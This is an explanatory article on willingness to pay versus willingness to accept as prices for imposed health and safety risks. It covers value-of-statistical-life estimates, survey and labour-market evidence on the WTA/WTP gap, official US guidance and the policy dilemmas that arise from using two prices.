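# Willingness to accept and willingness to pay as prices for imposed risk

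## Two prices for the same change in risk

Economists price a change in a person's circumstances in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit, such as a lower risk of death, or to avoid a harm. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a harm or forgoing a benefit. People usually name a much higher WTA than WTP when the change concerns their health or safety, and scholars disagree about which price should be used when one party's activity endangers others. The disagreement bears on chemical plants, flight paths, and the development of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

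A woman lives beside a factory whose owner keeps a tank of toxic gas on the site. The tank adds 1 in 10,000 to her chance of dying each year. The owner is willing to remove it if the neighbours contribute, and the most she would contribute is $1,000 a year, which is her WTP for the removal. If there were no tank and the owner wanted to install one, her WTA would be the least she would take each year to live with the same added risk. It might also be $1,000, it might be $5,000, or she might refuse any sum.

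The tank and the size of the risk are the same in both versions, but her reference state, the situation from which a person counts changes as gains or losses, is different. She counts the tank's removal as a gain if she is used to having it, and its arrival as a loss if she is used to living without it.

The entitlement is separate from the reference state. It is a legal or moral claim that determines who must buy from whom. If the owner is entitled to store gas there, she has to buy her safety, but if she is entitled to live free of the danger, the owner has to buy her permission. The reference state often matches the entitlement, but not always. For example, the tank may have stood there for thirty years, so that she thinks of it as part of the neighbourhood, although the owner never had any right to build it.

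The tank is an imposed risk, meaning one that a party's activity places on others who have not agreed to it. If the owner struck a bargain with her, the risk would no longer be imposed. The harder cases are those in which an authority prices the risk on people's behalf without asking them.

### The value of a statistical life

Sums for small risks are hard to compare with one another, so economists convert them to a common unit. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per expected death. To find it, divide the payment by the change in risk:

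$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

Adding up payments across a group gives the same figure. If 10,000 neighbours each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and prevent one death a year on average. In a similar example from the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), people would pay $50 on average to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, which gives a VSL of $5 million.

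The life is "statistical" because nobody knows beforehand whose death the money will prevent. *Valuation of Health Risks*, an encyclopedia article by the economist Henrik Andersson and co-authors, illustrates this with a cancer screening programme that lowers yearly deaths from five to four in a population of 10,000. Everyone's risk falls by the same amount, and no one can ever identify the person the screening saved.

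A VSL is therefore an exchange rate between money and small risks. The woman who would pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death has not offered to die for $10 million, and she probably could not raise $10 million to escape certain death. The name has misled enough people that some officials avoid it. The OECD notes that Britain and Canada prefer the term "value of a prevented fatality".

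Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to judge rules and public works. An analyst multiplies it by the number of deaths a measure should prevent and compares the result with the measure's cost. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the current VSL is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The OECD recommends $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $7.1 million for its members as a group, all in 2022 dollars. The department's own figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, almost 50% higher than the OECD's figure for the United States, so official estimates for a single country can differ widely even before considering the difference between WTP and WTA.

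Official VSLs rest mainly on the idea of what people would pay for safety, but a VSL can also be calculated from WTA. In 2018 the OECD described the calculation as dividing either WTP or WTA by the change in risk. If the woman would pay $1,000 to be rid of the tank but would need $5,000 to put up with a new one, her WTP gives a VSL of $10 million and her WTA gives one of $50 million.

In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) uses "willingness to pay" for both willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Readers of an analysis of an American environmental rule therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether it means what people would pay or what they would accept as compensation.

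The evidence behind a VSL comes from surveys or from markets. In a survey, researchers describe a change in risk and ask people what they would pay or accept for it. In a labour market, researchers estimate how much extra pay goes with more dangerous work. The OECD treats this labour-market trade as accepting compensation for higher risk, which makes it similar to the owner's offer to the woman, except that the worker applied for the job.

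### Four measures from two situations

A graph helps to distinguish the two prices. The horizontal axis shows the woman's chance of surviving the year, and the vertical axis shows her wealth. An indifference curve joins the combinations of wealth and survival she finds equally good. It slopes downwards because she would give up some money for a better chance of survival. It flattens as it falls because the more she has already spent on safety, the less she will give for the next small improvement. Andersson based the version of this graph in *Valuation of Health Risks* on lecture notes by James Hammitt, a Harvard economist who has written widely on the gap between WTP and WTA.

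Now draw two such curves. Suppose that she has $200,000 whether or not the tank is there. The lower curve passes through the point where she has $200,000 and lives beside the tank, and the higher curve through the point where she has $200,000 and no tank. The vertical distance between the curves is an amount of money, and there are two places to measure it:

- At the survival chance she has without the tank, the distance is what she could lose from her $200,000 before she was as badly off as she would be with the tank and all her money. This is her WTP.
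- At the survival chance she has with the tank, the distance is what she would need on top of her $200,000 to be as well off as she would be without the tank. This is her WTA.

Each price can arise in two ways, depending on whether the tank is already there, which gives four measures. Economists classify them using two terms that go back to John Hicks. Compensating variation takes her well-being before the change as its baseline, and is the sum that would return her to that level once the change has happened. Equivalent variation takes her well-being after the change as its baseline, and is the sum that would bring her to that level without the change.

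| Change | Who must buy | Her price | Hicks's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner removes an existing tank | The woman | The most she would pay for the improvement (WTP) | Compensating variation |
| The owner removes an existing tank | The owner | The least she would take to forgo the improvement (WTA) | Equivalent variation |
| The owner installs a new tank | The woman | The most she would pay to prevent the deterioration (WTP) | Equivalent variation |
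| The owner installs a new tank | The owner | The least she would take to bear the deterioration (WTA) | Compensating variation |

For an improvement, the compensating measure is a payment by the person who benefits (WTP), and the equivalent measure is WTA. As EPA explains in its appendix on economic theory, the labels are reversed when the change is for the worse. The word "compensating" can therefore mislead, because it suggests compensation, and hence WTA, in both cases. EPA also notes that when people cannot choose how much of something they get, as with clean air or the gas tank next door, the strict terms are compensating and equivalent "surplus". The more familiar "variation" will do here because the reasoning is the same.

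The four measures in the table correspond to only two distances on the graph. If she pays to remove an old tank or to stop a new one, she ends up with no tank and less money. If she accepts money to forgo a removal or to bear an installation, she ends up with a tank and more money. In standard theory, people care about where they end up and not about the reference state, so the two WTP measures should be equal, and so should the two WTA measures. A person who gives four different answers therefore shows that it matters to her which situation she regards as normal. Loss aversion is the best-known explanation of why it might.

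### The same change, or equal changes in opposite directions

Writers on the subject use "the gap between WTA and WTP" for two different comparisons.

One comparison holds the change in risk fixed and varies who has the entitlement. The owner proposes a new tank. If the owner has the right to build it, the price is what the woman would pay to stop it. If the right is hers, the price is what she would accept to allow it. The two levels of risk, with and without the tank, are the same in both cases.

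The other comparison starts from her present risk and considers an equal decrease and increase. Say that her yearly risk from all industrial accidents is 5 in 10,000. WTP is what she would pay to lower it to 4, and WTA is what she would accept to let it rise to 6, so the two prices are for different changes in risk. *Valuation of Health Risks* defines WTP and WTA this way, as prices for a reduction and an increase of the same size. Because the indifference curve bends, even a person with no attachment to the status quo would ask slightly more for the increase than she would pay for the reduction.

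Both comparisons yield a WTA/WTP ratio, which is WTA divided by WTP for the same change or for changes of equal size. A ratio of 1 means no gap. The two ratios can differ. Suppose the woman would pay $1,000 to remove an old tank and $3,000 to stop a new one, because she sees the new one as a loss, and would want $5,000 to live beside the new one. Comparing equal changes in opposite directions ($5,000 and $1,000) gives a ratio of 5, while comparing the two entitlements over the new tank ($5,000 and $3,000) gives about 1.7. A ratio from a survey of rises and falls in risk can therefore mislead when applied to a dispute about a single proposed hazard, because a person who has to pay to prevent that hazard is already facing a loss.

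### Why the prices should nearly coincide

For a small enough risk, standard theory predicts at most a small gap in either comparison. The trade-off between money and safety follows a smooth curve, and a change of 1 in 10,000 covers such a short stretch of it that the stretch is almost straight. The rate of exchange is therefore nearly the same in both directions. A payment of $1,000 is also only half of one per cent of the woman's $200,000, so a dollar is worth nearly as much to her after she receives the payment as after she makes it. Even if her rate of exchange were 1 per cent higher in one position than in the other, her price would move only from $1,000 to $1,010.

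This is why *Valuation of Health Risks* predicts nearly equal WTP and WTA for the small risk changes that public policy usually deals with. The article also predicts that both prices should be nearly proportional to the size of the change. She should be willing to pay a little less than twice as much for a reduction of 2 in 10,000 as for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, and should ask a little more than twice as much for an increase of 2 in 10,000 as for an increase of 1 in 10,000. The VSL is the rate per unit of risk that both prices approach as the change shrinks towards zero. The argument weakens as risks grow, and a person might not accept any sum for a large enough chance of death.

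Measured prices do not behave this way. The estimated gaps are often larger than standard theory can explain. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, treats them as worsening an existing problem for economists. A test of whether a project's winners could compensate its losers can give conflicting results when the two prices are far apart.

When someone else creates the risk, the choice between WTP and WTA also determines who holds the entitlement. Using WTP treats safety as something the neighbours must buy, whereas under WTA the owner must buy the right to expose them. If the new tank is worth $4,000 a year to the owner for each neighbour, and each neighbour would pay $3,000 to stop it but would need $5,000 to live with it, an authority will approve the tank if it counts WTP but refuse it if it counts WTA.

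## How large the gap is for health and safety risks

The larger the gap between the two prices, the more often the choice between them will decide whether an authority approves a hazard such as the tank. Most of the evidence on the size of the gap comes from surveys. An American survey about household chemicals and a New Zealand survey about road accidents show how researchers measure it and what can go wrong. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give an idea of how typical these two surveys are.

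### Insecticide and toilet cleaner

*An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) reports on interviews with over 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. All of them had used an outdoor insecticide or a toilet bowl cleaner in the past year, and each answered questions about one of these products.

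The interviewers asked people to suppose that their present brand of insecticide cost $10 a bottle, or their present brand of cleaner $2. Misusing the product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. For the insecticide these were inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning, and for the cleaner they were eye burns and "gassing", the lung damage that mixing the cleaner with bleach can cause. Parents of children under five considered child poisoning instead of skin poisoning or eye burns.

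Five questions were about safer versions of the product. For example, shoppers said the most extra they would pay if both injuries fell from 15 to 10 per 10,000 bottles. If a shopper thought other households would also become safer, the interviewer corrected the mistake and asked again, so that the answer would not include concern for strangers. A sixth question was about a more dangerous version, with both injuries rising from 15 to 16 per 10,000 bottles. Shoppers said what discount they would need to buy it, and if even a free bottle was not enough, the interviewer asked how much they would want to be paid to use it.

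Most of them would not name any sum. Depending on the product and the household, between 61.5% and 77.2% called the new version too risky to buy. The table gives the average answers of the others and what shoppers would pay for the safer version.

| Product and injuries | WTP for 5 fewer of each injury | WTP per injury pair | WTA for 1 more of each injury | WTA/WTP ratio | Refused any sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
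| Insecticide: inhalation and skin poisoning | $1.04 | $0.21 | $2.86 | 14 | 77.2% |
| Insecticide: inhalation and child poisoning | $1.84 | $0.37 | $3.19 | 9 | 68.1% |
| Cleaner: gassing and eye burns | $0.65 | $0.13 | $5.52 | 42 | 61.5% |
| Cleaner: gassing and child poisoning | $0.99 | $0.20 | $1.28 | 6 | 74.3% |

In the first row, shoppers would pay $1.04 a bottle to avoid five injuries of each type per 10,000 bottles, or about $0.21 to avoid one of each. Those who named a price for accepting one more of each wanted $2.86, nearly 14 times as much. Dividing by the change in risk, as for a VSL, gives about $2,100 for each pair of injuries avoided and $28,600 for each pair accepted.

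Dividing by five may exaggerate the gap, because the interviewers never asked about a reduction of just one injury, and people offered less for each further reduction. The same shoppers would add only $0.34 to go from five fewer injuries to ten fewer, so they might have paid more than $0.21 for the first one. In the extreme case, the whole $1.04 was for the first injury of each type and the other four added nothing. The ratio would then be just under 3, and the four ratios in the table would range from 1.3 to 8.5, so every group would still show a gap, though a much smaller one.

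The pattern also does not hold near zero risk. Shoppers in the first row would pay another $2.41 to eliminate the last five injuries of each type, about seven times what they would pay to eliminate the previous five. Viscusi and his co-authors call this a certainty premium, the extra value people place on removing a risk completely. A ratio calculated from the price of a completely safe product would therefore differ from the one in the table.

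The refusals are a bigger problem because the average WTA excludes everyone who refused, while the average WTP includes even those who would pay nothing. The $3.19 in the second row comes from about 36 of the 113 parents.

There is no neutral way to include the people who refused, because the result depends almost entirely on an amount that the analyst makes up for them. If each person who refused in the first row counts as wanting $10, the price of a bottle, the average WTA rises to about $8.40 and the ratio to 40. At $100 each, the ratio is over 370. The median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, is usually less affected by extreme values, but here more than half of each group refused, so the median answer is "no amount".

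Some of these answers may be protest responses, in which people reject the proposed trade instead of naming a price. A shopper also loses very little by refusing if other brands are available. Viscusi and colleagues cautioned that they had designed the study to test hypotheses about behaviour, not to estimate how much the population values these risks.

The paper attributes the gap to a reference risk effect, in which people react more strongly to a rise in probability above the level they are used to than to an equal fall. On this account, people exaggerate the size of the increase, so that going from 15 to 16 seems a bigger step than going from 16 to 15. Loss aversion, by contrast, means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. A loss-averse shopper may understand the probabilities correctly but mind the increase more than they value the decrease. The survey could not separate the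 two explanations. The paper also mentions regret as a possible explanation, since people may expect to blame themselves if they are injured after accepting a higher risk for money, and it calls for further research on whether people misperceive increases in risk.

### Moving to a more dangerous area

Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005), in *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life*, reported on a survey that dealt with some of these difficulties. New Zealand's Land Transport Safety Authority sponsored the survey, and interviewers spoke with a large, representative sample of the population in their homes in 1997 and 1998. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes.

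Respondents spent the first half preparing. They thought about what different injuries would be like, compared their household's road risks with the regional average, considered what else they could do with sums between $20 and $5,000, and practised the method of answering.

Respondents then imagined that their household had to move. Area X had the same road risks and cost of living as their present home. In Area Y, everyone in the household would be 20% more likely to be killed or injured on the roads, but the cost of living would be lower. A laptop showed the two options and changed the difference in living costs after each choice, until the respondent found it hard to choose. The difference at that point was the household's WTA. To find WTP, the interviewers replaced Area Y with Area Z, which had a higher cost of living and a lower road risk. The risk was 20% lower for half the sample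 and 50% lower for the other half. Because everyone had to move, no one could choose an area just to avoid the trouble of moving.

This design allowed several checks for bias:

- The first difference in living costs on the screen was $20, $100 or $400 a year, chosen at random. People often stay close to the first number they see, but the starting figure had no significant effect on the final answers.
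- The order of the WTA and WTP questions was also random, and it made no significant difference.
- People offered the larger reduction in risk would pay more for it. The median was $600 for a 50% reduction and $275 for a 20% reduction, and the VSLs calculated from the two did not differ significantly. In many other surveys people offer much the same sum whatever the size of the reduction, which makes it hard to trust a VSL based on their answers.

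The clearest comparison comes from the 510 people who considered a 20% change in both directions. Their median WTA was NZ$2,250 a year, about 8 times their median WTP of NZ$275. Eighty-nine people would pay no more than $10 for the safer area, but only ten would accept so little to live in the more dangerous one. To live in the more dangerous area, 148 either wanted more than $5,000 or refused any sum, while 35 would pay that much for the safer one.

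More than 90 of the 510 would not accept any finite sum. Guria and colleagues counted each refusal, and each WTA above $20,000, as $20,000, which gave a mean WTA of $6,280 and a mean WTP of $1,672, a ratio of about 3.8. Counting 90 refusals as $100,000 each would add about $14,000 to the mean WTA and raise the ratio to about 12. The median would stay the same, because fewer than a fifth of the group refused, so the ratio of 8 is the better guide to a typical household.

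The other half of the sample gave similar answers about the more dangerous area, with a median WTA of $3,000 and a capped mean of $6,704. Guria and his co-authors concluded that WTA was at least three or four times WTP, and that bias was unlikely to explain so large a difference. Officials in New Zealand were considering whether to use separate values for projects that raise road risks and projects that lower them.

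### Averages across many studies

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell 1999; journal version 2002) covers 45 studies of everything from coffee mugs to nuclear waste repositories. The mean WTA/WTP ratio across 201 experiments was 7.17, but the median was 2.60. Only about a tenth of the ratios were above 10.5, and the highest was 113. Horowitz and McConnell had already excluded a ratio of 2,858 from the first round of an experiment on food contaminated with salmonella. Including it in a simple average of 202 experiments would have added 14 to the mean.

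The geometric mean reduces the influence of such extremes by averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting the result back. For ratios of 2, 3 and 36, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 13.7, while the geometric mean is 6, the cube root of their product, 216. In a geometric mean, a ratio and its inverse also cancel out. If WTA is four times WTP in one study and a quarter of WTP in another, the geometric mean is 1, while the arithmetic mean is about 2.1.

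*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) used logarithms and found an overall ratio of 3.28, less than half the earlier figure.

| Type of good | Horowitz and McConnell (arithmetic mean) | Tuncel and Hammitt (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| All goods | 7.17 | 3.28 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 5.09 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | about 1.5 |

Part of the fall from 7.17 to 3.28 between the two reviews comes from how the ratios were averaged, so the gap did not necessarily halve. The reviews agree more closely on how the types of good compare. In both, the ratio for health and safety is more than three times the ratio for ordinary goods such as mugs and chocolate.

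The evidence on health and safety is nevertheless thin. Horowitz and McConnell's figure of 10.06 comes from 32 experiments in only five studies, one of which is the survey of shoppers in Greensboro. By comparison, the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL* covers more than 4,000 estimates of the VSL. Horowitz and McConnell's average is also distorted because it leaves out many of the people who objected most strongly. They excluded a British safety survey because 81% of the respondents would never accept the trade, and they included the Greensboro survey without the people who refused.

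A different selection of studies can give a much smaller gap. O'Brien, Gertsen and colleagues (2002), in *Is there a kink in consumers' threshold value for cost-effectiveness*, found WTA/WTP ratios of 1.1 to 3.6 in four safety studies and 1.9 to 6.4 in two healthcare studies. WTA was higher than WTP in every study they reviewed.

In later work on healthcare, the gap is smaller still and sometimes reversed. Across thirteen papers, the ratios ranged from 0.60 to 4.01, with a mean of 1.73. Researchers who pooled the answers of about 2,700 people from six of the data sets estimated a ratio of 1.86, or 1.70 after adjusting for age, sex and income. The ratio was higher among people with lower incomes, as one would expect if income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for.

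These papers mostly price services, such as a visit to a family doctor, methadone treatment, or an hour of care from a relative. Giving up a service differs from accepting a danger, so 1.73 is a poor guide to how much people would want to be paid to live beside the tank. The healthcare estimate of 1.86 leaves out the roughly 14% of respondents who gave zero as their WTP, their WTA or both, because zero has no logarithm. When the researchers replaced the zeros with small positive amounts, the ratio became much larger.

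### Which methods narrow the gap

Some survey methods narrow the gap, but poor methods do not seem to explain all of it. Önçüler and Sayman (2005), in *Effects of study design characteristics on the WTA–WTP disparity*, found that the gap was smaller when researchers reached a price through a series of offers, and when the same people gave both prices. It was larger when people paid directly than when they paid indirectly, for example through taxes. The New Zealand survey used a series of offers and took both prices from the same people, and its medians still differed by a factor of 8.

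The two reviews had opposite results for methods that reward people for giving their true price. In one such method, an auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by understating what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Horowitz and McConnell found higher ratios in studies that used such methods, while Tuncel and Hammitt found lower ones. Neither review supports the idea that the gap exists only because most surveys use imaginary money. Both found smaller gaps among students than among the general public, so recruiting students does not explain the gap either.

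Practice may narrow the gap. Tuncel and Hammitt found a smaller gap when people had experience of valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials, although Horowitz and McConnell had earlier judged the evidence on repetition to be mixed. Tuncel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps in more recent studies, and changes in study design explained only part of the decline. However, Horowitz and McConnell point out that the ratio matters most in environmental and other public decisions, where people are unlikely to have had any practice.

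### Small, familiar and individual risks

The health and safety figures mostly describe small changes in risks that people already run. The shoppers in Greensboro considered one extra injury of each type per 10,000 bottles of a product they used at home. The New Zealanders considered a one-fifth change in their own household's road risk. Another study in Horowitz and McConnell's collection asked 871 members of the public about fatal accidents at work and found a ratio of 2.56. Wage data also concern risks that workers take on individually.

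The respondents also had more choice than people usually have when someone else creates a risk. A shopper could decline to buy the bottle, and a household could choose the safer area, but the woman beside the factory might have to sell her house to escape the tank.

A few studies in the collection come closer to her situation. In four experiments about where to put unwelcome facilities such as waste sites, the mean ratio was 4.14, well below the average for health and safety. Horowitz and McConnell suggest that residents may have felt they already had something like a property right over the decision, which would make the site more like an ordinary private good. A small survey of residents about a factory's smell gave a ratio of about 7. With so few studies, it is hard to tell whether imposing a risk widens the gap.

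The figures are also hard to extend to larger risks. Before the main survey, Viscusi and his co-authors tested a version in which the risk of each injury rose by 5 per 10,000 bottles instead of 1. Almost everyone refused to buy the product at any price, so they could not calculate a meaningful ratio.

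## The case for using willingness to pay in both directions

Some economists would use WTP to value both increases and decreases in risk, at the same rate. If the woman beside the factory would pay $1,000 a year to have an old tank removed, an official deciding whether to allow a new one would count her loss as $1,000, however much she asked for to accept it. The VSL would be $10 million in both cases. These economists accept that people in surveys ask for much more to bear a risk than they would pay to remove it, but doubt that those answers should guide policy.

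### Answers limited by income

People cannot pay more than they have, so income limits how far anyone can exaggerate their WTP, and a protest response can be no lower than zero. WTA has no upper limit. Suppose 100 neighbours each put an honest value of $1,000 on the tank, whether they are paying or being paid. If ten protest by offering nothing, the average WTP falls to $900. If ten ask for $1 million instead, the average WTA rises to $100,900. An analyst using WTA also has to decide how to treat people who refuse any sum, as a majority of the shoppers in Greensboro did.

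The income limit makes WTP answers more stable but not necessarily more accurate, and they are probably too low. Guria and colleagues point out that people give protest answers to both WTA and WTP questions. Some object to a government agency exposing them to danger and answer that no amount would be enough, while others feel that they already pay enough tax and offer little or nothing for more safety. People may also answer as if they were bargaining. A man who thinks a change in risk is worth between $200 and $500 may say $200 when asked what he would pay and $500 when asked what he would accept.

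### Official guidance

American guidance favours WTP partly because it is easier to measure. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation for the president, issued Circular A-4 in 2003 to tell agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. The circular describes WTP as generally easier to measure than WTA, but accepts that WTA can also be valid. OMB also told agencies to prefer evidence from actual decisions to survey answers, other things being equal, in a passage that the Bureau of Land Management quotes. People in a market live with the results of their choices, while survey respondents may have little reason to think hard about a question.

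In 2023 OMB drafted a revision that treated the two prices as equally valid. W. Kip Viscusi, who co-wrote the Greensboro survey, was one of the outside reviewers. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), he objected that the draft called WTP and WTA "similar", which is true in theory but often untrue of measured values. OMB made only minor changes before it issued the final *Circular No. A-4* (2023) that November.

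In January 2025 the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, which still appears to be in force in 2026. Cordes (2026), another of the reviewers, describes the circular as a durable framework that has served six administrations.

Agencies sometimes use neither price. Gelman (2026), in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, quotes a *New York Times* report that EPA had stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by limits on fine particles and ozone. The agency now calculates only what the limits cost companies.

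Outside the United States, New Zealand adopted a WTP-based value for road safety in 1991 and was still using one in 2005.

### Workers who change jobs

American agencies take their VSLs mainly from the extra pay for dangerous work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use WTP, because a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay seems to reveal a WTA. *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates* (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, 2014) explains how large the difference could be. A typical labour-market VSL was $7 million in 2000 dollars. If that figure is a WTA, and WTA is about seven times WTP, as in Horowitz and McConnell's review, the VSL based on WTP would be only $1 million, and many safety rules would cost more than they were worth.

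Kniesner and colleagues looked for a gap between WTA and WTP among men who changed jobs. A man who moves to more dangerous work for higher pay reveals something about his WTA, and a man who takes a pay cut for safer work reveals something about his WTP. The data came from a long-running American survey and covered 2,036 male heads of household, interviewed every two years from 1993 to 2001. To measure risk, the economists divided jobs into 720 combinations of industry and occupation and calculated the rate of fatal injuries in each. The average rate was about 6 deaths a year per 100,000 workers.

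Following the same men over time avoids a problem with comparing different workers. Highly skilled workers can often get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which can make it look as if danger lowers wages. When researchers compare a man's pay with his own earlier pay, any skills that have stayed the same drop out of the comparison. But some men's pay also grows faster than others', whatever the risk. The main model therefore compares changes in growth:

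Δ² ln *w* = *α* Δ²*p* + *β* Δ²*X* + Δ²*u*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *p* is the fatality rate in the man's line of work, *X* stands for other characteristics such as age and union membership, and *u* covers everything else. The symbol Δ² means the change over one two-year interval minus the change over the previous one. For example, if a man's pay rose by 4% and then by 6%, Δ² ln *w* is about 2 percentage points. The coefficient *α* measures how much acceleration in pay goes with a given acceleration in risk.

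The VSL is *α* multiplied by average yearly pay and scaled to one expected death. The baseline estimates, in 2001 dollars, were $7.7 million for men who changed industry or occupation at any time in the period, and $8.3 million when the economists counted only the years in which a change took place. A VSL of $7.7 million means a man receives about $77 more a year for each extra 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed.

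These baseline estimates assume the same rate in both directions. To test this assumption, the economists estimated separate rates for moves to riskier and safer work, once using the fatality rate for a single year and once using a three-year average, which reduces the effect of chance fluctuations in the number of deaths.

| Job changers | Fatality rate | Single rate | Moves to riskier work (WTA) | Moves to safer work (WTP) | Upper limit for WTA/WTP ratio |
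|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who ever changed | One year | $7.7m | $6.5m | $6.6m | 2.8 |
| Men who ever changed | Three-year average | $12.1m | $7.1m | $12.7m | 1.4 |
| Years of change only | One year | $8.3m | $8.3m | $6.8m | 3.4 |
| Years of change only | Three-year average | $12.5m | $7.2m | $13.1m | 1.4 |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio. None of the differences between WTA and WTP is statistically significant, and with the three-year average the WTA estimate is lower than the WTP estimate. Across all ten comparisons, including those from the paper's simpler models, WTA was higher than WTP in seven, and the average WTA was about 17% above the average WTP.

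A strong dislike of pay cuts should have produced a larger gap. Kniesner and colleagues show that if a worker gives the loss from a pay cut an extra weight of *λ*, the WTA/WTP ratio becomes

(1 − *p* + *λ*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

Since *p* is tiny, the ratio of WTA to WTP is almost exactly 1 + *λ*. A worker who feels a pay cut twice as strongly as the standard model assumes has a *λ* of 1 and a ratio of about 2. A special dislike of added danger would also push the ratio above 1, but by raising WTA instead of lowering WTP. A ratio near 1 is therefore evidence against both effects.

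The estimates are imprecise, however. With one-year fatality rates, the 95% confidence interval for every WTA and WTP estimate included zero. The first WTA estimate in the table, $6.5 million, has an interval from −$4.0 million to $17.2 million. Ratios of 5 or 6 could not be ruled out in some of the simpler models. Even the limits of 2.8 and 3.4 are not firm, because a ratio has no clear upper limit when its denominator could be zero. The three-year figures are more informative because their WTP estimates are clearly above zero. The study is good evidence that the gap for job changers is smaller than the factor of 8 in New Zealand, but it does not show that there is no gap.

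### Risks that people choose

Workers also differ from people who have a risk imposed on them. A worker can learn about a job's dangers by doing it, can look for another job, and receives the extra pay. Kniesner and colleagues suggest that experience and repeated choices may be why they found so little difference. They accept that the gap may matter in other settings and that WTA may be the right measure for some policies.

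The choice to move affects the results in two opposite ways. Among the men who move, it should make the gap between WTA and WTP look larger than it is. A man takes a riskier job only if the raise is at least as much as he requires, so the raise is an upper bound on his WTA. A man who moves to a safer job gives up no more pay than he is willing to, so his pay cut is a lower bound on his WTP. A measured ratio of WTA to WTP near 1 is therefore stronger evidence against a gap than it first seems.

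But men who would need a very large raise to accept more danger, or who would refuse at any wage, stay in their current jobs. Their WTA never appears in the data, much as the average WTA in Greensboro left out the shoppers who refused. An employer needs to attract only the workers who mind the danger least, while a new tank endangers everyone on the street. So even if WTA truly equals WTP among job changers, there could be a large gap between the two among the neighbours.

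### Whether dangerous jobs pay more

The job-change evidence also depends on whether hazard pay exists. If dangerous jobs paid no extra, the estimates of WTA and WTP might agree only because both were really zero.

Gelman, a statistician, doubts economists have shown that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs, a view he credits to the work of the economist Peter Dorman. The *New York Times* explained the VSL using lumberjacks who earn an extra $1,000 a year for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $1 million. Gelman suspected that the example was invented.

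Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that Dorman's criticism was fair in the 1990s, when economists relied on survey data with a few statistical controls, but that better-designed studies have since found a pay premium for risk. Readers pointed to research on fishing crews in Alaska and on how wages respond to safety inspections. Another reader cited the journal of William Brewer, who visited the mercury mines at New Idria, California, in the 1860s. Men there earned $20 a day for cleaning the condensers, and three or four days of the work ruined the health of many of them.

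A reply, apparently by Dorman, accepts that Alaskan crews may well receive hazard pay, because the danger is obvious and good deckhands are probably scarce. It objects that the study did not properly separate the danger of fishing in bad weather from its unpleasantness. It also argues that hazard pay probably varies widely between jobs, and that workers who need their jobs may deny the danger to themselves and so ask for less pay.

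These replies strongly suggest that hazard pay sometimes exists, but one average rate may not describe how much workers in general value their safety. Kniesner and colleagues' single-rate estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, which is some evidence of a premium, but the estimated VSL among men who did not change jobs was either insignificant or negative. Viscusi accepts that older studies with poorer risk data may have overstated the VSL by 70–80%, because studies with larger estimates were more likely to be published. He maintains that the best available evidence comes from labour-market studies that use the national census of fatal work injuries, as Kniesner and colleagues did.

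### Three policy dilemmas

Even if people really have two prices, using both can lead officials to decisions that are hard to defend. Guria and colleagues, whose own survey found a large gap between the two, describe three such cases. In the second and third, they assume a value of $4 million for preventing a death, based on WTP, and $10 million for causing one, based on WTA.

If officials value reductions in risk at the WTP rate and increases at the WTA rate, they may keep a safety rule that they would not adopt today. Suppose that a rule costs $100 million a year and that officials adopted it because they expected it to prevent 30 deaths, worth $120 million at the WTP rate. It actually prevents 15, worth $60 million, which is less than the rule costs. Repealing it would save $100 million, but the 15 extra deaths would count as a loss of $150 million at the WTA rate, so officials would keep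 the rule.

Guria and his co-authors find this uncomfortable but offer a defence. People may have become used to the safer roads and now feel they would lose more by giving them up than they gained by getting them. If their WTA reflects well-informed preferences, and they are comfortable with the consequences once someone explains them, the case for using two values would be very strong. Officials would then have to be especially careful in estimating a rule's benefits before adopting it, because it would be hard to undo.

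Suppose a road project would cost $80 million and prevent 30 deaths. At $4 million per death, its benefits are worth $120 million, but it just misses a place in the budget. Repealing an existing rule would save $80 million and cause 10 deaths. If officials also value those deaths at $4 million each, the loss is $40 million, so they can repeal the rule and spend the savings on the project, for a net saving of 20 lives. If they value those deaths at $10 million each, the loss is $100 million, which is more than repeal would save. They therefore keep the rule and the project goes unfunded, so 20 more people die than if they had repealed the rule and funded the project.

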